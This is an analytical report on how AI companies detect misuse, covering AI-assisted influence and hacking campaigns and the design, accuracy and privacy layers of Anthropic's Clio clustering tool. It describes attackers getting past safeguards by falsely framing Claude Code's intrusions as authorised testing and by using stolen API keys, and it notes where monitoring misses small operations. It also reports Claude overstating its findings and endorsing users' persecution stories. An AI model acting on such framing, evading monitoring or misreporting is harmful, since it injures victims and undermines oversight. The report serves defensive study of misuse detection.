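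The view counts OpenAI had reported in February for a single batch of AI-generated posts suggest why. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Even with a good model, an operation still needs someone with an audience to publish its content. ChatGPT may have helped the Iranian operators get published, since they used it to improve their articles and pitches, but nobody knows how many editors would have accepted the unimproved versions.

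Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that OpenAI rated the two operations Four and Five out of six and called them the first high-impact campaigns it had reported. The Five appears to be OpenAI's first, but in February the company had already placed an operation called "No Bell" at the low end of Four because African news sites had carried some of its articles. Whether the two operations were the first high-impact campaigns therefore depends on where high impact begins on the scale.

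None of these ratings measures whether anyone changed their mind, and a provider can't determine that from its chat records. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

### Cyber abuse

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them, sorted the stolen files and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The criminal had given it standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

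Criminals had done all of these things before, but here one person did them with an agent that also made many of the decisions. It chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to set the demands, which ranged from $75,000 to around $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid, or what led it to the criminal. After banning the accounts, it began building a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers weren't well suited to detecting it.

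Anthropic published its next major case in November 2025 and linked it to the Chinese state. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated it for about ten days. It found that the attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

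That was much more autonomy than anyone had reported before in state-linked espionage. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the human operators still had to check its results.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated had taken up this way of working. One such attacker was GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for the suspected Russian espionage group that had AI rebuild its malware. The group mainly targeted Ukraine's government, military and diplomats, with a particular interest in drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took email from at least eight organisations through their cloud accounts. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also compromised at least three companies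 that operate hotel WiFi, to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

The rebuilding is the most important new element. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers normally have to spend time making another. GTG-20006's AI agents did the rebuilding, while the people mainly refined the process. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now get around new detections faster than defenders could develop them, "at least in theory". That qualification is appropriate because the case shows that the group could automate the repairs, but doesn't show how much more it stole as a result.

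Other investigators' work supports parts of this case. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft Threat Intelligence described the hotel WiFi method, which it calls CaptiveCrunch. However, the evidence of what Claude did still comes from Anthropic.

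The size of the campaign is less certain. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations across several regions, but also reported that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies. The total evidently depends on whether scanned organisations count as targets.

In the 2026 cases, criminals also increasingly steal API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at a customer's expense. This makes investigators' work harder because the activity appears to come from the customer who owns the key, so registration and payment details point to the wrong person. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A different group used stolen keys while attacking roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

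Google has evidence from break-ins as well as from its Gemini models, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) drew on both and described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this. Evidence from break-ins could reveal misuse of any company's model, including one running on the attacker's own computer, but it is often harder to establish what the AI contributed.

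### Why the companies' readings differ

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its investigations had found no evidence of new tactics and that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. The trade publication CyberScoop saw this as part of a long-running theme. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals.

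Models improved a lot in those eleven months, which probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Anthropic had published the extortion case two months before OpenAI's report. Google's assessment also changed sooner than the dates alone would suggest. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware that alters its behaviour while it runs. Yet the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 12 February, covering the last quarter of 2025, again emphasised productivity gains. Both things were presumably happening at once, and Google had to choose which to put first in each summary.

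How people used the models matters more. In one of OpenAI's October 2025 cases, Russian-speaking criminals asked ChatGPT for pieces of code, which they then probably assembled into malware elsewhere. OpenAI noted that its models had not run any of the attackers' tools. In Anthropic's extortion case, Claude Code worked inside the victims' networks. A company that sees only the first kind of use will naturally conclude that AI is just a helpful assistant, but that description is hard to apply to the second kind.

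OpenAI and Anthropic also used different tests. OpenAI considered whether its models had given attackers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Anthropic looks at "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. If one person uses AI and well-known techniques to extort 17 organisations in a month, that person may have gained no new ability by OpenAI's test but a great deal of uplift by Anthropic's. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement, so comparing threat reports requires knowing which test each one uses.

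Case selection has the same effect. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, so they were likely to make AI's effect look large. It is less clear how OpenAI chose its October 2025 cases, which included several hacking groups that outside researchers already knew about. Groups with established methods are probably more likely to add AI to them than to develop new ones.

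The type of misuse explains a good part of the remaining disagreement. In October 2026, a month after Anthropic's report, OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian false fronts "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". It had said almost the same about hacking a year earlier, and models had improved since then. A hacking agent can find out within seconds whether an attempt has worked and then try another. Someone planting propaganda has to wait for an editor to accept an article and for readers to care about it, and a better model speeds up only some of that. So OpenAI could easily be right about propaganda while Anthropic is right about hacking.

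Even for hacking, Anthropic's cases support only part of its claim. GTG-20006 already appeared to be a capable state group, so it shows skilled people working faster. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, who stole data from a software company's customers, belong to a collective already known for large thefts. Two of the operators in another case were undergraduates in China, but both were studying computing and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so neither was clearly a novice.

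The hacker who used stolen keys comes closest to showing that skill no longer matters. Working alone, this person used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, broke into at least four websites, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. That is a lot for one person, but Anthropic did not report what the hacker could do without Claude, and a talented programmer would have been dangerous anyway. These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many. Showing that skill no longer matters would require comparing novices and experts who both use AI, which case studies can't do.

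### What a published case can establish

A well-documented case shows that something has happened at least once, which is enough for some decisions. For example, the GTG-20006 case gives a company that sells security software good reason to test its product against malware that keeps changing, whether there is one such group or fifty.

Budgets and forecasts depend on how common each kind of misuse is, which these cases can't show. Anthropic wrote that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in a majority of the cyber operations it described. But Anthropic selected those cases as its most notable, so most hacking-related misuse could still be people asking for help with a script. The same limit applies to its statement that every class of attacker it investigated now uses agents in this way. Its separate study of 832 banned accounts is a better starting point for estimating frequency,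 although it has selection problems of its own.

Findings of no misuse need similar care. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The models' safeguards may have stopped it, attackers may have found older models good enough, or some may have used the newer models and hidden it well. Readers would need to know how thoroughly Anthropic searched before taking much reassurance from this.

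Loss and audience figures are even less reliable when they come from the offenders. In Date Bait, False Witness and the Poipet case, OpenAI relied heavily on what scammers typed into ChatGPT, and each time it warned that it couldn't verify the amounts. Journalists covering such cases can easily repeat the amounts without the warning.

### The dispute over verification

Security researchers quickly criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report, largely because it contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont complained that outsiders therefore couldn't check it, and thought existing defences would probably detect the tools involved. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much useful work from models that often frustrate everyone else. Soon after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests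 per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The complaint about indicators was fair. Security companies routinely publish them, and claims about a new kind of attack need at least as much support as claims about a familiar one. Anthropic's August 2025 report had a similar weakness. Its ransom notes and summaries of the criminal's work were simulated, which protected the victims but prevented readers from comparing the notes with real ones.

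Anthropic had some reasons to withhold details. Publishing them can help attackers cover their traces and can identify victims, and the company had told the affected organisations and the authorities what it found. In the August case, it had also shared technical indicators privately with partners. Private sharing can protect people just as well as publication does, but it leaves everyone else unable to judge the report.

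The September 2026 report largely addressed the complaint. It included indicators for several of the hacking cases, including network addresses the attackers used, Telegram group identifiers and places where they sent stolen data. It also named the malware in the GTG-20006 case. A security team can search its own records for these traces, and a match would be evidence of the attack that doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgement.

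A match would still reveal almost nothing about the AI's role, because a network address looks the same in a victim's records whether a person or an agent sent the commands. It therefore wouldn't help check the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the November 2025 campaign. It also isn't obvious what that percentage measures. If it is a share of commands, an agent that issues thousands of them will account for nearly all of the activity, even if a person made every important decision.

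Tentler's doubt is easier to answer than it was in 2025 because Anthropic has now described several unrelated groups using agents for much of an attack, though all of these descriptions come from one company. Anthropic could publish the rule it used to attribute work to people or AI, and let an independent investigator read a sample of the attackers' sessions under a confidentiality agreement. The investigator could apply the rule to the sample and report how closely the results matched Anthropic's.

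## Clustering conversations to find patterns nobody searched for

Investigators can only examine operations that come to their attention, and Anthropic built Clio partly to find operations they haven't noticed. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's prompts and most of its settings, so outsiders can follow how it processes a conversation at each step.

### From one conversation to a cluster

One worked example comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. In that example, a user asked for a social media caption for a short video about why local small businesses should use video marketing.

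Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) answers a fixed set of questions about each one, and these answers are called facets. The question for the topic is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer must be at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. In this example, the model answered that the user wanted a caption for a video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. The user had written "video marketing", so the summary was slightly wrong, but this probably didn't affect which group Clio put the conversation in.

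Other facets include a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. An ordinary program can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns.

Next, an embedding model turns the topic summary into a list of 768 numbers. Clio embeds only the summary, so details the summary omits can't influence the grouping. In another WildChat example, a user pasted in a question about the American colonists that ended with "(1 Point)", which suggests it came from a graded quiz. The summary describes a request to answer multiple-choice history questions but leaves out the "(1 Point)", so anyone looking for students who cheat would lose the best clue.

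Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Someone chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

J = Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, μ(i) is the average of the embeddings in its cluster, and the sum covers every conversation. The goal of k-means is to keep each conversation close to the centre of its cluster. Because the formula squares the distances, a conversation three times as far from its centre adds nine times as much to the total. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

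Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with two caption requests at (1, 1) and (1, 3) and two requests for Minecraft help at (7, 1) and (7, 3). If k is 2, grouping them by topic puts the centres at (1, 2) and (7, 2), and J is 4. Pairing each caption request with the Minecraft request that has the same second number puts the centres at (4, 1) and (4, 3), and J is 36. The second grouping is much worse, but k-means will stop there if it starts with those centres, because every conversation is already nearest to its own centre. Programmers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

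K-means also puts every conversation in exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. An unusual request therefore joins the nearest cluster and may go unnoticed there. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well. They also wrote that conversations vary continuously and don't form clearly separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

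### Naming the clusters and arranging them on a map

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it write a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The caption request went into a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

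A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to read through, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and uses k-means again to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each. Claude suggests broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category, and then renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level. For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top shrinks to a tenth at each step, so the middle level has about 100.

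The caption request's middle-level category was "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms". Its top-level category was about digital marketing strategies for businesses, which is quite far from one person wanting a caption. That category could easily include a network of spam accounts without its name changing, so reviewers looking for abuse need to read the lower levels.

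Finally, Clio reduces the 768 numbers to two and displays the clusters on a map. Staff can zoom in, colour the clusters by another facet, or see how a cluster has changed over time. For example, they could look for clusters that are growing quickly or where Claude often refuses. This step affects what a reviewer notices first, but it doesn't find anything new.

### Choices that change the result

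The facet, or attribute used to cluster conversations, matters most. Clustering by topic groups people who ask about the same subject. Tamkin and colleagues give prompting style as another option, which would group people who write requests in the same way. Suppose one firm uses a single template to order fake reviews of blenders, hotels and dentists. Clio would probably scatter these requests if it clustered them by topic, but might keep them together if it clustered them by style.

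The wording of the question can also produce false patterns. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is sedentary. If the question is what is wrong with each conversation, Claude will find something wrong with all of them. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. It removed one facet from the University of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

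Even with a good question, cluster names tend to sound worse than the conversations they describe. The prompts Claude follows to name clusters include an instruction not to hesitate to identify harmful topics, and the prompts for building the hierarchy include a slight preference for names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic found that ordinary legal guidance could be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias is reasonable in a tool for finding leads, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but may overlook a harmful cluster with an innocent name. However, it makes the names a poor basis for estimating how much harm occurs.

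The number of clusters, k, determines how fine the groups are. Tamkin and colleagues assumed about 100 conversations per cluster when they estimated costs. If k is too low, a small network of abusers will share a cluster with many innocent people. If k is too high, the network may split across several clusters that each look unremarkable. Anthropic keeps its actual values secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity Clio would probably fail to show as a separate cluster. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from calculating the limit.

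Sample sizes in the 2024 analyses of usage and safety classifiers ranged from 500,000 to about 2.3 million conversations. In some runs, Clio picks conversations at random, so length doesn't affect a conversation's chance of being included. In others, it picks Claude's answers at random and keeps the conversations they came from, so a conversation with twenty answers is about twenty times as likely to be included as one with a single answer. Compared with the first method, the second would under-represent an automated spammer that opens a new conversation for every request.

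Staff also decide which traffic to include. They can have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keep only those that match, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI might disempower its users, sampled 1,499,397 interactions from eight days in December 2025 and kept 110,233 of them, or 7.35%. Screening makes it practical to examine one subject in more detail, but it excludes conversations about anything else.

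### How accurate it is and what it costs

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose correct categories they already knew. To create the chats, they specified 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide each into narrower topics, write requests in 15 languages and continue the conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

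Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, in 18 categories. This figure is more relevant to misuse than the better-known 94%. Tamkin and colleagues thought Claude's evasiveness explained some of the drop, because it affected Clio's work and made the synthetic chats worse. Some of the categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

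In the final step of both tests, Clio had the list of correct categories and only had to match clusters to them, so neither figure measures how well it discovers something new. Tamkin and colleagues also ran it without the list and judged the resulting groups sensible overall, but some were odd. For instance, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a group about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems.

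The synthetic chats were also easier to detect than real misuse. Each category had roughly a thousand chats, or about 5% of the total, whereas a new fraud might account for twenty conversations in a million. Claude both wrote and summarised the chats, so the test might miss slang or indirect phrasing that real people use. Nobody was trying to disguise a request. The test scored only topics, so it couldn't show whether Clio would reveal that many accounts were working together. A better test would hide small, disguised networks of accounts in real traffic and count how many the reviewers found.

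In manual checks of real conversations, reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some out. Such omissions could affect many conversations, since Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

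That error rate is low enough for choosing what to investigate, but too high for automatically banning everyone in a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not issue such bans. The check covered only the clusters that Clio had formed, so it can't show which patterns Clio failed to cluster. Anthropic has since warned that the published accuracy figures apply to facets about topics, not to those where Claude judges its own behaviour or a user's emotions.

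The computing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Of this, $45.00 paid for Haiku to read and summarise the conversations, $3.75 for naming the clusters, and about six cents for building the hierarchy. The estimate assumes that each conversation is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and gets one short summary. It excludes the privacy audit and staff salaries.

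Conversations with AI agents can be much longer. In early 2025, Sumers and colleagues were summarising computer-use interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the prices in the 2024 estimate, the same run would cost about $2,500 if conversations averaged 100,000 tokens. A large company could still afford that, and staff time is probably the bigger expense. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the company's pilot with outside researchers as slow and resource-intensive.

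### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, including anything that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. If the user who wanted a caption named their bakery and its town, four privacy layers should keep those details from the people who read the results when Clio runs for research.

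The first layer is the instruction to leave names and places out of the summary. If Claude includes them anyway, the second layer is the aggregation threshold, which would remove a cluster containing only the baker's own chats. In the third, the model that names the clusters is also told to exclude private details. In the fourth, a separate model rates each finished name and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes anything below 3. One example given to this model scores a request about the website of a named bubble tea shop as a 2, so a description that names the bakery should be removed too.

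Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the cluster descriptions scored below 4. The results are encouraging, but the auditor model itself made the measurements, so they would leave out any private details it doesn't recognise. The auditor was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples, where the private ones were harmless cluster descriptions with fictional personal details added.

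Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that the four layers are precautions without a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* later showed that an attacker could get past all of them in a local copy of Clio.

### The version that looks for abuse

For safety work, Anthropic uses a modified system that lacks much of this protection. Its page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this system as "a different version of Clio".

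| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers of conversations and accounts | Yes | No |
| Automated privacy audit of clusters | Yes | No |
| Staff can trace results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Researchers and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Traffic | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some API traffic |

The changes make sense because a minimum number of accounts would hide an operation that uses only a few, and the audit would remove a cluster whose name revealed the company behind a spam campaign. Anthropic also can't ban anyone without knowing which accounts are involved. Tamkin and colleagues give "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a cluster name that would justify examining individual accounts.

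They mention switching off only the thresholds and the audit, so the two instructions to omit private details presumably stay in place. If so, a reviewer looking at the fake blender reviews would see many requests about a kitchen appliance but wouldn't learn the brand without opening the conversations. The pipeline also clusters only summaries of what people wrote, so the payment cards and network addresses that investigators use to connect accounts don't affect the groups.

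Anthropic therefore uses one version of the tool to find abusers and shows researchers a different, privacy-preserving version, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. The measurements on 5,000 conversations test all four layers, two of which the safety version lacks. In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from the data Anthropic was sharing with outside researchers, but the audit's threat model explicitly excluded Anthropic's own internal use of the tool. Similarly, Anthropic's successes in finding networks of abusive accounts don't show that someone with the research version could have found them.

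Anthropic has been open about having two versions of Clio, but readers can easily miss this. In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic first explained that human analysts could see only the higher-level clusters, and further down that its safety team could use those clusters to identify individual accounts for review. Someone who read only the first half would misunderstand how Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules.

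The safety version may or may not be worse for privacy overall, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic's reviewers could already read conversations flagged for violating its rules. They may read fewer innocent conversations than before if clusters help them choose better, or more if they routinely open clusters that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many conversations its reviewers open in a typical safety run and how many of those lead to action, neither of which Tamkin and colleagues reported.

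The research version can also provide leads, because Anthropic routinely gives the aggregated results to its Safeguards team when they reveal violations. The team learns that a kind of misuse exists but not who is responsible, so it would presumably have to run its own search to find the accounts.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic Insights, the pipeline that Anthropic described in August 2026, works much like the original. Claude still answers questions about each conversation, and k-means still groups the open-ended answers. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic recommends using those counts to estimate how common something is, because two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

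Two changes make the research version less suitable for spotting small operations. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small to meet the threshold, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. It also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, after the Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Both changes are sensible privacy protections, and neither should affect the safety version if it still runs without thresholds.

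Anthropic's staff also read every open-ended cluster before sharing it with the outside researchers, and they removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. When a cluster described misuse, they redacted it only if it explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The published data is therefore a reasonable source on what people attempt but a poor source on new ways to get around safeguards.

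Other companies have analysed their traffic in similar ways, but *CLIOPATRA* describes Clio as the only well-documented system with strong privacy claims. Tamkin and colleagues cite an earlier study that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories, and another from OpenAI that identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI has since published a fixed list of 24 topics for classifying ChatGPT conversations. A fixed list makes it easier to compare one month with the next, but a use that isn't on the list is at best counted in a catch-all category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an outside study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied both OpenAI's list and a clustering method that used no list. The uses specific to each country appeared in the clusters. A type of fraud common in only one country might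 well appear there too.

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal privacy guarantee, which Clio does not. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published results. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure in some versions. When ε is 0.04, that factor is about 1.04, so readers can learn almost nothing from the results about whether a particular conversation was included.

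To achieve this, Urania adds random noise when it calculates the cluster centres and sizes, and it skips clusters that appear too small. A model then takes several conversations from each cluster and gives each one up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. This prevents private details from passing directly into the description. But if the list has no suitable keyword for a new kind of misuse, the description will be poor or will make the misuse look like something familiar.

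Stronger privacy also removed a lot of detail. As Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the overlap with the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio fell from 72% to 8%. They couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. A company relying on such a system to find abuse would need to know this, since rare topics seem the most likely to disappear.

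*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger application of Urania, to 2.1 million conversations in which people had used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. The analysis produced roughly 800 clusters with an ε of at most 0.04, which is far stricter than any setting Liu and colleagues tested. Random sampling probably explains part of the difference, because most conversations were left out of the sample and so could not affect the results.

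The study was not designed to find unfamiliar uses. Tucker-Ray and colleagues first sorted the conversations into five broad categories and dropped those that were unclear or fitted none of them. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched social media trends they already knew about, and they excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. These choices were reasonable for describing popular uses of an image generator, but the researchers would probably have discarded a new form of misuse.

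## What clustering has caught, and how small an operation it can detect

By December 2024, Anthropic had used Clio to find at least three cases of coordinated abuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe each in a short paragraph but don't say how many accounts or conversations were involved.

### Three networks of accounts

In late September 2024, Anthropic found many automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use keywords to rank higher in search results, so asking for them is ordinary marketing work. Nothing in a single conversation would have justified a flag from a classifier, and a person reading it probably wouldn't have noticed anything odd either. The accounts broke the rules only by working together. They used the free version of Claude.ai, so whoever ran them may have spread out the requests to avoid its usage limits.

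Clio put the requests for keywords in one large cluster. Honest users also ask for keywords, but they want them for bakeries, dentists and thousands of other things, so a large cluster about a single topic is unusual. Staff then examined the accounts and banned them. Tamkin and colleagues didn't describe what staff found, so it isn't clear how much of the evidence came from the cluster and how much from the account records.

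In the second case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation did break Anthropic's rules, so a classifier could have caught them one at a time. Clustering mainly made the behaviour look more serious, by showing that the accounts were coordinated. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of this kind, but it banned these because of the coordination.

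The third case, in which several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission, is the weakest evidence for clustering. Tamkin and colleagues wrote only that a large amount of traffic from these accounts suggested violations, and a simple count of requests per account might have revealed that too. A reseller's customers would also ask about many subjects, so clustering by topic would tend to scatter their requests.

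Clustering did have an advantage over searching for repeated text. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed, and Clio grouped them because their meaning was similar. An operator can evade a text search fairly easily by rewording a template for every account, but has to change what they are asking for to end up in a different cluster.

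All three were abuses of the service itself, not frauds, influence operations or hacking campaigns. Such abuses tend to be highly repetitive, which makes them well suited to clustering. These successes therefore don't show that clustering would work as well on a romance scam whose operators use a chatbot for translation, bookkeeping and tax advice.

### Watching a product launch and an election

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse but couldn't predict them. In October 2024, it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Its staff had tested the model for risks before the release but didn't expect to have found them all. Afterward, they used Claude to pick out conversations in which it was operating a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them.

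Tamkin and colleagues wrote that the safety team used the results to improve its safeguards, understand the harms better and act against accounts. They didn't name the harms or say how many accounts it acted against. One reason may be that they published no results from API traffic, which safety runs also cover.

They reported slightly more about the 2024 US elections, for which Clio clustered only conversations about politics and voting. Staff found harmless uses, such as explaining the political system and helping with academic research, as well as some clusters that needed a closer look. They often ran Clio again on these, then did limited reading of conversations and removed accounts where justified. Narrowing the search with a second run before opening any conversations is sensible because it reduces the number of innocent people whose chats staff read.

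Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited. Staff had been worried about targeted disinformation, the impersonation of candidates and election officials, and harms that nobody had thought of, but Tamkin and colleagues gave no example of any of these. There may have been none to find, or Anthropic may have preferred not to describe them. Either way, the election case is reasonable evidence that clustering can find violations of a known rule, but weak evidence that it can find a new kind of misuse.

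### Findings from 2025 and 2026

No AI company appears to have since announced another abuse network found by clustering, although clustering could have contributed to cases that Anthropic attributes to "internal detections". In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, some clusters revealed violations. Anthropic gave the example of a category of people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity, but didn't name the activity or say whether any of these clusters led to an investigation.

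The most detailed public results concern harm to users themselves. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some clusters, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another cluster, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude also told them when to send each message, and they came back for the next one.

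Threat investigators would probably never have found these patterns, because there was no operation to expose. User complaints would also have been a poor guide. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

However, the researchers had defined the three kinds of distortion before they started. Clustering gave them a much more detailed picture of harms they already suspected, which is useful but different from discovering a harm nobody had considered. It also helped that many people were having similar conversations. In a sample of 1.5 million, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean well over a thousand conversations, far more than a fraud run by a small team would leave.

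### Checking the safety classifiers

Clio can also help find mistakes in safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. For each cluster, they compared the average of Claude's 1-to-5 concern scores with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

Clusters with higher concern scores tended to have higher flag rates (r = 0.71). Differences in concern scores account for roughly half of the variation in flag rates (r² ≈ 0.5). Some of the rest comes from clusters where the two methods disagree, and these are the ones worth examining. A high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing something, while a low score with many flags suggests false alarms.

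The false alarms included requests for help with CVs. Tamkin and colleagues thought the personal information in a CV might have looked like an attempt to target or track someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and programming questions related to security or networking. False alarms about programming matter most for finding hackers, because investigators will waste a lot of time if many of their alerts are about ordinary network administrators.

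The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, for example. They flagged only 60% of a cluster named "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% of one named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

The classifiers would have missed 40% and 69% of the violations only if every conversation in both clusters broke the rules. Cluster names tend to sound worse than the conversations in them, and role-play with "sensitive themes" could easily include some permitted fiction. Users whose conversations weren't flagged also didn't necessarily get what they wanted, since Claude may have refused, and Anthropic had other classifiers that weren't part of the comparison.

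The comparison also treats the concern score as the correct answer. To test the score, reviewers rated 200 conversations, and their ranking agreed well with Claude's (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of these conversations, and the other half were chosen at random. Telling obviously harmful conversations from mostly harmless ones is fairly easy. The test probably included few harmful conversations that the safety tools had missed, which are the ones this method is supposed to find.

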